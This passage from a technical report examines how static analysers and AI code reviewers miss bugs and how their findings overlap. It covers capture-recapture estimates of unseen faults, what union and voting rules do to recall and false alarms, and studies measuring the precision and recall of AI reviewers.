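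Analysers do much better in tests on artificial bugs. *Inferring The Best Static Analysis Tool for Null Pointer Dereference* (Alqaradaghi and Kozsik, 2022) used 181 examples of the same mistake from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of small programs written for testing analysers. Infer found 166 of these (92%), compared with 10 of Tomassi and Rubio-González's 102 real bugs (10%). Alqaradaghi and Kozsik had switched on an extra analysis in Infer, which may explain some of the gap. But artificial bugs are also easier to find. They usually involve a change to a single instruction, as *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* (2022) points out.

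Results for security faults vary widely. *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri harzevili, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested five tools on 410 security bugs in libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and the tools found six (1.5%). The paper cites earlier work on conventional projects in which analysers detected between 20% and 53% of the bugs. One bug the five tools missed was a buffer overflow in TensorFlow. To find it, an analyser would have to recognise TensorFlow's own commands for checking data and follow a value from the user's request into the library's inner code, which none of them could do.

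All these studies are biased against analysers, because their collections include only bugs that survived the checks each project already used. If a developer runs SpotBugs before committing a change and fixes what it reports, those bugs never appear in the project's history. The studies therefore measure recall on the remaining bugs, which is likely to be lower than recall on all the mistakes programmers make. But the remaining bugs are the ones that matter to a team that already runs one analyser and is considering another.

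### Why they miss them

Liu and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen bugs that all six tools had missed. Recognising nineteen of them required knowledge of the program's subject. In a library for handling dates, for example, the code filled in a default year that was not a leap year, so it could not read "29 February". The code looks correct to someone who does not know the calendar. Seven bugs appeared only under very unusual conditions, such as when a decimal number in a calculation was extremely close to a simple fraction. The last four were logic errors, including a function that computed a matrix property incorrectly because it put the columns in the wrong order.

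With a sample of 30, the share of missed bugs that depend on subject knowledge could plausibly be from about 45% to 78%. Still, the result suggests that another general-purpose analyser would also miss many of these bugs, because it too would lack subject knowledge, such as a rule about leap years.

Some misses are easier to correct. Habib and Pradel found that variants of existing checks could have caught some of the bugs missed by the tools they tested. Mehrpour and LaToza looked at defects people had found in code review and tried to express them as rules. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023), a summary of their work, static analysis might detect as many as three quarters of these defects. That figure is an upper limit on what future tools could do. Somebody would first have to write the rules, many of which might be useful in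 only one project, and the rules would produce false alarms too.

### Estimating the number of unseen faults

A team with no list of known bugs in its new code can use the overlap between two tools' findings to roughly estimate how many faults remain. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

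Suppose tool A finds 40 real faults, tool B finds 30, and 6 faults are on both lists. A found 6 of B's 30 faults, which is 20%. If A is equally good at finding all the others, then its 40 faults are 20% of the total, and the total is 200. As a formula,

estimated total = faults found by A × faults found by B / faults found by both = 40 × 30 / 6 = 200.

The tools have found 40 + 30 − 6 = 64 different faults, so 136 of the estimated 200 would still be in the code. If the two lists had 24 faults in common, the estimated total would be 50, with 46 found and only 4 remaining. Low overlap among real findings is therefore a bad sign. However, the estimate is unstable when few faults are shared. With 4 in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be 300, and with 8 it would be 150.

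The calculation assumes that both tools examined the same version of the code, that every finding counted is real, and that someone has correctly worked out which findings describe the same fault. It also assumes independence, which here means that B is no more and no less likely to find a fault if A has found it. Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If *N* is the true number of faults, *a* and *b* are the two tools' recalls, and *c* is the covariance between A's and B's chances of finding each fault, then the tools will share about *N*(*ab* + *c*) faults, and the estimate will be about

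*N* × *ab* / (*ab* + *c*).

This equals *N* only if *c* is zero. When the tools specialise in different faults, *c* is negative and the estimate is too high. When both catch the easy faults and miss the hard ones, *c* is positive and the estimate is too low.

The effect can be large. Suppose a program has 100 memory errors and 100 injection flaws. Tool A finds 80 of the memory errors and 10 of the injection flaws, while tool B finds 10 and 80. If their detections are independent within each type, they share 8 faults of each type, and the estimated total is 90 × 90 / 16, or about 506, when the true total is 200. If B instead finds 80 memory errors and 10 injection flaws, as A does, they share 64 memory errors and 1 injection flaw, and the estimate drops to about 125. Each tool's recall is 45% in both cases.

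The studies of missing objects allow a test on actual tools, because the true totals are known.

| Pair of tools | Found by one | Found by the other | Found by both | Found in total | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different specialities (invented) | 90 | 90 | 16 | 164 | 506 | 200 |
| Same speciality (invented) | 90 | 90 | 65 | 115 | 125 | 200 |
| Checker Framework and Eradicate, real bugs | 11 | 20 | 7 | 24 | 31 | 102 |
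| SonarQube and SpotBugs, artificial bugs | 118 | 129 | 106 | 141 | 144 | 181 |

For both real pairs of tools, the estimate of how many bugs remain after both have run is much too low. For Checker Framework and Eradicate, which Tomassi and Rubio-González tested, the estimate is about 7, but 78 remained. For SonarQube and SpotBugs, the estimate is 3, but 40 remained. Alqaradaghi and Kozsik explain that the 106 bugs found by both SonarQube and SpotBugs were straightforward. Of the remaining 40, Infer found 25, which required following data between classes in different files. All three tools missed the other 15, in which the missing object was inside a list or similar structure.

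These 15 are a shared blind spot, a kind of fault that several checkers all tend to miss. Capture-recapture cannot detect a shared blind spot, because faults that neither tool can find do not affect any of the numbers in the formula. The estimate of 31 real bugs is close to the 30 that all five tools found between them. This may be luck, but it is what one would expect if the method counts only the bugs that such tools can find. For tools that look for the same kind of fault, it is therefore safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

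False alarms instead raise the estimate. SonarQube also flagged 80 sound functions in the artificial tests, while SpotBugs, at the setting used in the table, flagged none. Among real findings, the two tools have a Jaccard similarity of 75% (106 out of 141). Including the false alarms lowers the similarity to 48% (106 out of 221) and raises the estimated total from 144 to 241, although the number of missed faults stays the same. Failing to recognise that two warnings describe the same bug, as in the OpenPnP example, also lowers the overlap and raises the estimate.

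Low overlap among real findings is thus a sign that many faults remain unseen, unless the tools specialise in different faults. Low overlap among all findings can also result from false alarms. The six-tool study's 0.4% figure could not have shown how many faults remained, even if it had been a correct rate of agreement, because it covered false alarms as well as real findings. A team can learn about unseen faults from overlap only after checking which findings are real, at least in a sample.

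## What happens to false alarms and missed faults when checkers are combined?

A team that combines several checkers can usually catch more faults or raise fewer false alarms, but rarely both. For example, suppose three checkers each review the same 1,000 code changes, of which 100 are faulty. Each checker flags half of the faulty changes (50% recall) and a tenth of the sound ones (a 10% false positive rate). One checker alone therefore flags 50 faulty changes and 90 sound ones, a precision of 36%. The result of using all three depends on the rule for combining them and on how often they make the same mistakes.

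### Checkers that err independently

The simplest assumption is independence, for real findings and false alarms alike. Under the union rule, a faulty change escapes only if every checker misses it. If each of *n* checkers has recall *r*, the chance of that is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The same reasoning applies to sound changes and the false positive rate *f*, so

union recall = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

union false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

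The three checkers combined have a recall of 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% and a false positive rate of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. On average, they catch 87.5 of the 100 faulty changes and raise false alarms on 243.9 of the 900 sound ones.

Under a voting rule that requires two of three checkers, a faulty change counts as caught if exactly two flag it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

voting recall = 3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³.

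Replacing *r* with *f* gives the false positive rate. For a vote of at least *k* out of *n* checkers, the formula is the sum of [*n*! / (*j*!(*n* − *j*)!)] *r*ʲ(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ʲ over every *j* from *k* to *n*.

| Rule | Faulty changes caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Any of three (union) | 87.5 | 243.9 | 26% |
| At least two of three | 50 | 25.2 | 66% |
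| All three | 12.5 | 0.9 | 93% |

The union's precision of 26% is an average over all three checkers, and it hides how little the last one contributes.

| Checker added | New faulty changes | New false alarms | Share of new findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Second | 25 | 81 | 24% |
| Third | 12.5 | 72.9 | 15% |

The second checker also flags 50 faulty changes and raises 90 false alarms, but the first checker had already flagged 25 of those faulty changes and only nine of the false alarms. With each further checker, the ratio of new real findings to new false alarms is multiplied by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*), here 0.56. The ratio shrinks whenever recall is higher than the false positive rate, as it is for any checker that does better than flagging changes at random. The third checker can still be worth running if catching one more faulty change justifies dealing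 with about six false alarms.

In this example, two-of-three voting cuts false alarms from 90 to 25 and keeps recall at 50%, but recall holds steady only because each checker finds exactly half of the faults. Voting would raise recall to 78% if each checker found 70% of the faults, and lower it to 22% if each found 30%. The analysers in the studies of real bugs mostly found far fewer than half, so a team that makes them vote should expect to miss more faults than it would with one of them alone.

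### Shared blind spots and shared false alarms

Now suppose that 40 of the 100 faulty changes contain a kind of fault that none of the checkers can detect. Each checker finds five sixths of the other 60, so its recall is still 50%, and its individual test results would not reveal the difference. The union now catches 59.7 faulty changes instead of 87.5. If the false alarms remain independent, its precision falls to 20%. The second checker catches 8.3 more faulty changes and adds 81 false alarms. The third catches 1.4 more and adds 72.9, so only 2% of its new findings are real.

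The shared blind spot also makes a lack of warnings less reassuring. When one checker reports nothing about a change, the chance that the change is faulty falls from 10% to 5.8%. If three independent checkers report nothing, the chance is 1.9%. With the shared blind spot, it is 5.8%, so three checkers that report nothing give no more assurance than one.

False alarms can coincide too. Suppose 180 of the 900 sound changes contain something that looks like a fault, such as a custom cleaning function that no checker recognises. Each checker independently flags half of those 180 and none of the other 720, so its false positive rate is still 10%.

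| Rule | Independent errors | 40 faults hidden from all checkers | False alarms only on 180 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 50 real, 90 false (36%) | 50 real, 90 false (36%) | 50 real, 90 false (36%) |
| Any of three | 87.5 real, 243.9 false (26%) | 59.7 real, 243.9 false (20%) | 87.5 real, 157.5 false (36%) |
| At least two of three | 50 real, 25.2 false (66%) | 55.6 real, 25.2 false (69%) | 50 real, 90 false (36%) |
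| All three | 12.5 real, 0.9 false (93%) | 34.7 real, 0.9 false (97%) | 12.5 real, 22.5 false (36%) |

When checkers raise the same false alarms, their union contains fewer in total, but voting cannot filter them out. In the last column, the checkers respond to the 180 suspicious-looking changes exactly as they respond to the 100 faulty ones, so vote counts are the same for both groups and precision is 36% under every rule. A shared blind spot removes most of the union's gain but slightly improves voting, because the checkers catch the same easy faults.

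A third possibility is that the checkers specialise. If each of three checkers finds 30 of 100 faults and no two find the same one, the union catches 90 and a two-of-three vote catches none. Independent checkers with the same recall would catch about 66 under the union rule and 22 by voting. Voting discards any finding that only one checker reports, but when checkers specialise, a real fault is normally reported by only one.

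### Why separate work does not give separate errors

Two checkers can make the same mistakes even if their developers shared no code. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) explains this with a "difficulty function", θ(*i*), which is the chance that a method fails to find a possible fault *i*. The average of θ over all possible faults is the method's miss rate.

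Suppose a team applies the same method twice, for example by testing a program with two separate sets of random inputs. For any particular fault the two attempts are independent, so the chance that both miss it is θ(*i*)². Averaged over all faults, this is

share missed by both = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If misses were independent across all faults, the chance that two attempts both miss a fault would be the square of the average θ. The variance of θ adds to that chance, and it is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. No real method achieves this, so repeating a method always finds fewer faults than independence predicts. A fault missed on the first attempt is probably a hard one. In the blind-spot example, θ is 1 for 40 faults and 1/6 for the other 60. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.167, so two checkers together miss 41.7 of the 100 faults instead of 25.

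For two different methods, A and B, the covariance of their difficulty functions replaces the variance:

share missed by both = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance.

When each method tends to find faults the other misses, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer faults than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two runs of method A would work as well as two runs of method B, one run of each works better than two runs of either, even if the covariance is positive. Running the same AI reviewer again on the same change amounts to using one method twice. Telling how different two language models are requires data on their errors.

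Littlewood and colleagues tried out their theory on data from an earlier experiment with railway signalling programs. Researchers had put eight faults into each of two programs and asked 27 students to look for them by reading the code and 36 others by testing. Some faults were much easier for one group to find. In the second program, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues used these individual miss rates to calculate what pairs of people would miss.

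| Who looks for the faults | Missed in program 1 | Missed in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| A reader and a tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| A reader and a tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair was best for both programs, but compared with what independence predicts, it did slightly worse on the first program and better on the second, even though each method's own miss rate hardly changed. With 16 faults and student volunteers, the percentages themselves mean little outside the experiment, but the difference between programs shows that a team cannot infer how well checkers will work together from how well each works alone.

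Littlewood and colleagues add that faults vary in how often they cause failures, from constantly to almost never, so a method may do little to make a program more reliable if most of the faults it finds rarely cause failures. Their formulas still hold if each fault counts in proportion to the failures it causes.

The idea of a difficulty function came from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter picks the majority's answer. Its supporters expected separate teams to make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1985) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million inputs. The versions were very reliable, and six never failed, but two or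 more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single version failed on average 700 times in a million, while a majority vote of three versions failed 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, a majority vote of three typical versions would have failed only about 1.5 times in a million (3 × 0.0007²). A team that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate of its voting system by a factor of more than 20.

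Many of the faults behind the joint failures seemed unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, yet they affected the same inputs. Critics, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, blamed the result on a casual development process and said a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that none of the critics' own experiments had properly tested for independence. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, which again found that failures were not independent.

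Knight and Leveson studied programs that compute answers, not programs that look for faults, so their numbers can't be applied to checkers. Their experiment does show that when separate organisations write programs, the separation is weak evidence that the programs' errors are independent. If some inputs are hard for everyone who programs a task, some faults may well be hard for everyone who builds a checker.

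### What the union rule adds in practice

Smart contracts, small blockchain programs that hold and transfer money, provide one of the clearest cases of checkers missing the same faults. In *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts*, Durieux, Abreu and colleagues (2019) ran nine analysers on 69 contracts with 115 known vulnerabilities. The best tool, Mythril, found 31 (27%). The best pair, Mythril and Slither, found 42 (37%), and all nine tools together found 48 (42%). If each tool had missed faults independently of the others, their individual detection rates would imply a combined total of about 79 (69%).

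About half of the shortfall comes from kinds of fault that no tool detected. These three categories contained 39 of the 115 vulnerabilities, including 31 cases of "bad randomness", where someone who helps run the blockchain can influence a supposedly random outcome. Durieux and colleagues note that the tools were never designed to detect this. If the tools' misses were independent, together they would have detected about 64 of the other 76 vulnerabilities, but they detected only 48. One likely reason is that three of the nine tools, HoneyBadger, Maian and Osiris, extend a fourth, Oyente.

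The nine tools produced 769 reports on these contracts, 215 of them from Mythril. Slither added 83 reports and found 11 known vulnerabilities that Mythril had missed. The other seven tools added 471 reports and found six more, so the number of extra reports per additional known vulnerability rose about tenfold. Some of those reports may describe real faults that nobody had listed, and others repeat what another tool had already reported.

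At least one tool reported a vulnerability in 93% of 47,518 contracts taken from the blockchain. Taking the union of the tools' reports therefore flags nearly every contract, which gives a developer no guidance about where to look.

C programs show a larger gain from combining tools, also at a high cost. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, tested six analysers on 192 real vulnerabilities. In their most lenient scoring, any finding in any affected function counted as a detection. The best single tool, a commercial product that they do not name, missed 47% of the vulnerabilities, and the best combination missed 30%. In the strictest scoring, a tool had to flag every affected function and name the right class of fault. The best tool then missed 80% and the best combination 69%. (The paper's summary describes the gain as "21 to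 34 percentage points", but those are numbers of vulnerabilities. The gain in percentage points is 11 to 17.)

The combinations flagged an additional 15% of the 55,203 functions, or about 8,300. They caught one more known vulnerability for every 240 to 390 additional functions flagged. The researchers did not measure precision, so some of those functions may contain other real faults. Chance explains part of the gain under the lenient scoring. Flagging 8,300 more functions at random would have caught about 15 of the 90 vulnerabilities that the commercial tool missed, compared with the 34 that the combination caught.

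Under each way of scoring, one of the six tools found nothing that the other five had missed. Infer did poorly on its own but was in every best combination. The tools also shared weaknesses. When a finding had to name the right class of vulnerability to count, all six together detected only two of the 19 vulnerabilities that involved poor control of the program's flow or failure to make data safe before using it.

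### When an extra checker is worth more than the first

Results for web security analysers are more favourable. *Finding SQL Injection and Cross Site Scripting Vulnerabilities* (Algaith, Nunes and colleagues, 2018) compared every combination of five tools on plugins for WordPress, the website software. The tools looked for SQL injection and for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a malicious script in another visitor's browser. *An empirical study on combining diverse static analysis tools* (Nunes, Medeiros and colleagues) ran the same five tools on WordPress plugins and on about 20,000 small artificial test programs. Both studies counted vulnerable lines of code. The counts below come from the studies' tables, with a few reconstructed from rounded rates.

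| Code and type of fault | Tool added | New real findings | New false alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial programs, SQL injection | WeVerca (first) | 234 | 1,086 | 18% |
| | Pixy | 108 | 521 | 17% |
| | RIPS | 13 | 465 | 3% |
| Plugins, SQL injection | phpSAFE (first) | 379 | 53 | 88% |
| | RIPS | 127 | about 93 | 58% |
| | WAP | 77 | 0 | 100% |
| Plugins, cross-site scripting | RIPS (first) | 2,880 | 454 | 86% |
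| | phpSAFE | about 1,308 | about 139 | 90% |

The artificial programs (the rows cover the largest group of SQL injection tests) follow the pattern of the three-checker example, with almost nothing left for the third tool to find. On the plugins, two of the added tools had a higher share of real findings than the tool before them. WAP added 77 vulnerable lines with no false alarms, and phpSAFE's additions to RIPS had a higher share of real findings than RIPS alone. Yield therefore falls with each added checker when the checkers are equally good and err independently, but it need not fall when the added tool is precise and finds different faults.

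Adding tools did not always help on the plugins either. Pixy found 64 lines with SQL injection flaws, but phpSAFE, RIPS and WAP also found all of them. Nunes and colleagues also report cases where another tool added only false alarms.

The five tools' combined reports included 91% of the SQL injection flaws in the plugins and almost all of the cross-site scripting flaws. These recall figures need caution because the researchers built the list of true flaws mostly from the tools' own findings, after checking them by hand. The only other source was a public database of known vulnerabilities, so a flaw that no tool reported was usually not on the list.

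In the study by Nunes and colleagues, that database listed 84 lines vulnerable to SQL injection. The tools found 675 vulnerable lines, and the two lists together contained 738, so the tools must have missed 63 of the 84. Their combined recall was therefore 25% on the faults that other people had reported, compared with 91% on the combined list. Some of the missed lines may be in files that one or more tools failed to process. Still, a team that measures a stack's recall against the stack's own confirmed findings will overestimate it.

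Whether a second tool helps also depends on how strong the first one is. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) scores pairs of tools on a related task, detecting harmful packages in the main public library of JavaScript code. It uses F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. Under the union rule, the two strongest tools lost 0.05 and 0.04 on average when paired with another, because most partners added more false alarms than new detections. A weaker tool, SocketAI, gained 0.08. The best pair still beat every single tool, so a strong checker can benefit from a partner, though most of the available partners made it worse.

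### What voting discards

Algaith and colleagues also tested voting. These are the SQL injection results for phpSAFE, RIPS and WAP, next to the results we would expect from their separate recalls if the tools detected vulnerabilities independently.

| Rule | Actual recall | Recall if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Best single tool (phpSAFE) | 59% | – |
| Any of three | 90% | 77% |
| At least two of three | 19% | 29% |
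| All three | 1% | 4% |

The vote lost two thirds of what phpSAFE found on its own. The tools seem to specialise. For example, phpSAFE and WAP can properly analyse object-oriented code, which accounts for 509 of the 647 vulnerable lines, but RIPS cannot. phpSAFE and RIPS shared 55 real findings, about half of the 107 expected if their findings were independent.

The tools may appear more specialised than they are because the list of flaws is incomplete. By the capture-recapture formula, two independent tools would produce an overlap of 55 if the plugins contained about 1,250 vulnerable lines instead of 647. Either way, the vote keeps 125 confirmed findings and drops 458.

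phpSAFE and RIPS both flagged 22 or 23 of the same sound lines, although only one would be expected if their false alarms were independent. WAP raised no false alarms, so these shared ones are the only false alarms that pass a two-of-three vote. (The study's table implies that only about six pass, which does not fit its figures for phpSAFE and RIPS together.) With 22 or 23, the vote's precision is about 85%, slightly worse than the 88% of phpSAFE alone. Voting made this stack worse on both measures because the tools agreed less than expected on real faults and much more than expected on false alarms.

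For cross-site scripting, voting raised precision from 86% for RIPS alone to about 92%, but recall fell from 66% to 21%. The npm study found that agreement worked better for IntelGuard and Packj. IntelGuard compares a package with known cases, while Packj flags risky system calls, many of them in legitimate packages. Packages that both flagged were nearly always malicious. Voting can filter out false alarms only when the tools raise them for different reasons, as these two did.

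Several tools can be wrong about the same smart contract. Some fraudsters write contracts that only appear to have a flaw. A would-be thief sends money to exploit the flaw and loses it. HoneyBadger looks for these traps, so when it reports a contract, the apparent vulnerability is probably not real. Durieux and colleagues found 15 contracts that HoneyBadger had identified as traps and three other tools had all flagged for the same type of vulnerability. Requiring three tools to agree would not have filtered out any of these reports. The traps are deliberate, but ordinary code can also accidentally contain a pattern that several checkers treat as suspicious.

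Requiring many tools to agree can also exclude whole types of fault. Among the 47,518 contracts from the blockchain, four or more tools agreed on an arithmetic fault in 937 and on one other type of fault in 133. Four or more never agreed on any of the remaining types, in some cases because fewer than four of the tools look for them.

The best combination depends on how much harm missed flaws and false alarms do. Nunes and colleagues ranked the combinations for four situations, from critical software, where a missed flaw is very harmful, to low-budget projects, where nobody has time for false alarms. For critical plugins, phpSAFE, RIPS and WAP under the union rule came first, finding 95% of the flaws on the researchers' list. For low-budget plugins, WAP alone came first, with 96% precision, but it found only 11% of the listed flaws.

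The ranking also changed with the code. Pixy, a tool last updated in 2007, was in only one of the eight best combinations for the plugins but in five of the six best for the artificial programs. Most of the artificial programs don't use object-oriented code, which Pixy cannot handle. A combination that does well in a published benchmark may therefore do poorly on a team's own code.

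## How accurate are AI reviewers, and how much do their findings overlap?

Developers of AI reviewers, like those of static analysers, must decide how likely a problem must be before the tool reports it. OpenAI wanted its reviewer to report fewer problems and be right more often. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company built it. The reviewer is part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, two OpenAI models for programming. It checks every pull request inside the company, and in October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

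### Why OpenAI favoured precision

Because developers tend to bypass noisy tools, Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for comments that developers would trust. They want each comment to have a high expected value, which they define as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm).

P(correct) and P(incorrect) are the probabilities that the comment is right and wrong, respectively. C(saved) is the cost that a correct comment avoids, and C(human verification) is the cost of checking the comment. C(false alarm) is the cost of any further damage from an incorrect comment, such as a needless change to working code.

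Suppose a review comment takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10 (the figures are invented). If the fault would take up two hours later on, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 15% chance of being right. If the fault would take up 20 minutes, the chance must be above 67%. If it would take up only five minutes, even a comment that is certain to be right isn't worth making, because checking it takes longer. OpenAI's own example of such a fault is a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

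Under the formula, then, a team should require high precision on minor problems but accept many false alarms to catch a serious one. OpenAI lets users adjust this balance with written instructions, from reporting only critical faults to reporting as many findings as possible. It uses much more sensitive checkers when training models to write code, because false alarms during training don't take up a developer's time.

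Most earlier AI reviewers received only the diff (the lines that a pull request adds or removes) and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but a reviewer may need code from elsewhere to find a fault or rule one out. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

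Repository access doesn't always improve both precision and recall. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. Given only the diff and the pull request's title and description, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 43% of the problems on the researchers' list (its recall), with a precision of 9%. When it could explore the repository through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, its precision rose to 40% but its recall fell to 10%. With the same tool, GPT-5.2's recall fell from 47% to 3%, while its precision rose only from 7% to 10%. The benefit of repository access may therefore depend on how well the model and its tools suit each other. Both models now have successors, which may use such tools better.

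### OpenAI's results on AI-written and human-written code

The reviewer leaves comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Both rates are far higher than the 16% of FindBugs warnings that Google's engineers fixed in 2009. But a developer can now ask Codex to make the change, so acting on a doubtful comment takes much less effort than it did then.

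Trębacz and colleagues take the two rates as a sign that the reviewer works about equally well on both kinds of code, though they acknowledge that the pull requests may differ. They also ran GPT-5.1-Codex on code with known faults from OpenAI's own projects and varied how much computing it could use for each review. In this test, though, the model consistently found a larger share of the faults in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall on Codex-written code fell faster when they reduced the computing available.

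Recall on all faults is probably lower than this test suggests for either kind of code. The known faults came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so the list omits faults that both generations of reviewer miss. The recall of the WordPress analysers looked too high for the same reason. The reviewer and the coding agent also run on the same model, which could give them the same blind spots.

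### What developers say about AI comments

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, outside researchers Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a competing product, CodeRabbit. They collected 31,073 of its comments that developers had replied to, in 239 GitHub projects. They worked out categories for the replies by hand on a sample of 297, then had GPT-5.1 label the rest.

| Developer's response | Share of all comments with a reply | Share of rejections |
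|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 36.4% | – |
| Started a discussion | 7.3% | – |
| Rejected as a false positive | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| Rejected as an intended trade-off | 13.3% | 23.7% |
| Rejected as a matter of preference | 10.3% | 18.3% |
| Rejected as out of scope | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Rejected as redundant | 2.6% | 4.7% |

Developers rejected 56.3% of CodeRabbit's comments but called only about a quarter of all its comments false alarms. Most of the other rejected comments described something real that the developer had done on purpose, already knew about, or did not want to deal with in that pull request. By this count, CodeRabbit's precision could be as high as 76%, better than most of the static analysers in the earlier studies, but a reader would still consider more than half of its comments not worth acting on.

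The labelling rules raise the rejection rate. A reply counted as a rejection unless the developer agreed with the comment, planned to act on it, or brought in another person. A reply that only asked CodeRabbit a question would therefore count as a rejection.

The bigger problem is that developers replied to only about 9% of the 332,693 comments the researchers gathered. Developers who don't reply may have fixed the code because they agreed with the comment or ignored it because they found it silly, so the acceptance rate for all the comments could in principle be anywhere from 3% to 94%.

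The data run from September 2023 to September 2025, during which CodeRabbit changed its underlying models. The accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month, so the two-year average probably understates the product's performance at the end. CodeRabbit feeds the results of more than 25 static analysis tools to its language model, so the study measures a small stack of these tools and the model together.

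In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied 7,416 comments that 29 reviewer bots left on 4,532 pull requests written by AI agents. They had GPT-5.1 rate each comment from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.7 for conciseness but only 6.9 for relevance to the code. Pull requests with more comments tended to have less relevant comments (a correlation of −0.2) and to take longer to merge (0.19). Fatima and colleagues conclude that bots should make fewer, more targeted comments.

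That fits OpenAI's preference for precision but only weakly supports it. Both correlations are small, and a large or difficult change could attract more comments and take longer to merge. Over half of the comments fitted none of the study's main types, such as bug fixes or testing, and many were status messages or remarks about configuration. The study did not check whether any of the comments were correct.

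### Why acceptance is not proof

As with static analysis warnings, a developer's response to a comment does not show whether the comment is right. A developer may accept a mistaken comment because they trust the reviewer, or because adding a harmless check is quicker than working out whether the code needs it.

Developers also reject comments that are correct. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, CodeRabbit pointed out that a new function did not handle errors. The developer reasonably replied that the project was still a prototype and that error handling could wait. In another case, CodeRabbit warned that a web page might go on loading data forever, and the developer answered that the server decides whether there is another page to load. The study counts this warning as a false alarm on the developer's word. The developer may well be right, but developers can be mistaken about their own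 code.

Experts often disagree about AI review comments too. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked three expert developers to label 60 comments from a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 as a known bug, another valid point, or noise. Pairs of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments, whereas choosing labels evenly at random would give 33% agreement. The inspectors in the six-tool study agreed much more about static analysis warnings. One likely reason is that a warning comes with a written rule to check it against, while an AI comment may make a broad claim about design or intent.

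Researchers often use language models as judges to save time, and these models disagree even more. Pereira and colleagues had three models judge the same comments. The table gives the share of comments that each model considered useful. A comment counted as useful if it identified the known bug or made another valid point.

| Model behind the reviewer | Judged by GPT-5.4 | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judged by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
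|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 79% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87% | 63% | 34% |

The reviewer based on GPT-5 mini had a precision of 98% according to one judge and 42% according to another. All three judges ranked these reviewers in the same order, so one judge's comparison is more reliable than any single percentage. Precision figures from different studies can't be compared unless the same people or models did the judging.

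### How many known bugs do AI reviewers find?

Researchers can avoid some of this by testing reviewers on bugs that people have already confirmed and fixed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests that had each introduced such a bug, drawn from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found only later.

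The best reviewer used Claude Opus 5 with GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Its top five findings included the known bug in 71.9% of cases. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 47.7% on the same test, and Yang and colleagues date the improvement to between February and July 2026. Newer models have come out since then, so the best current result is probably higher.

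These numbers are far higher than the 4.5% of bugs that three static analysers together found in Habib and Pradel's study, although the bugs came from different projects. They also measure only recall. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, and roughly one in eight matched the known bug. The rest could be false alarms or real faults that nobody had recorded.

The same reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 pull requests from a large company's private code. There, 23% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but this difference accounted for only a fifth of the performance gap. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects, including the later fixes, during training, which would make the main results too favourable.

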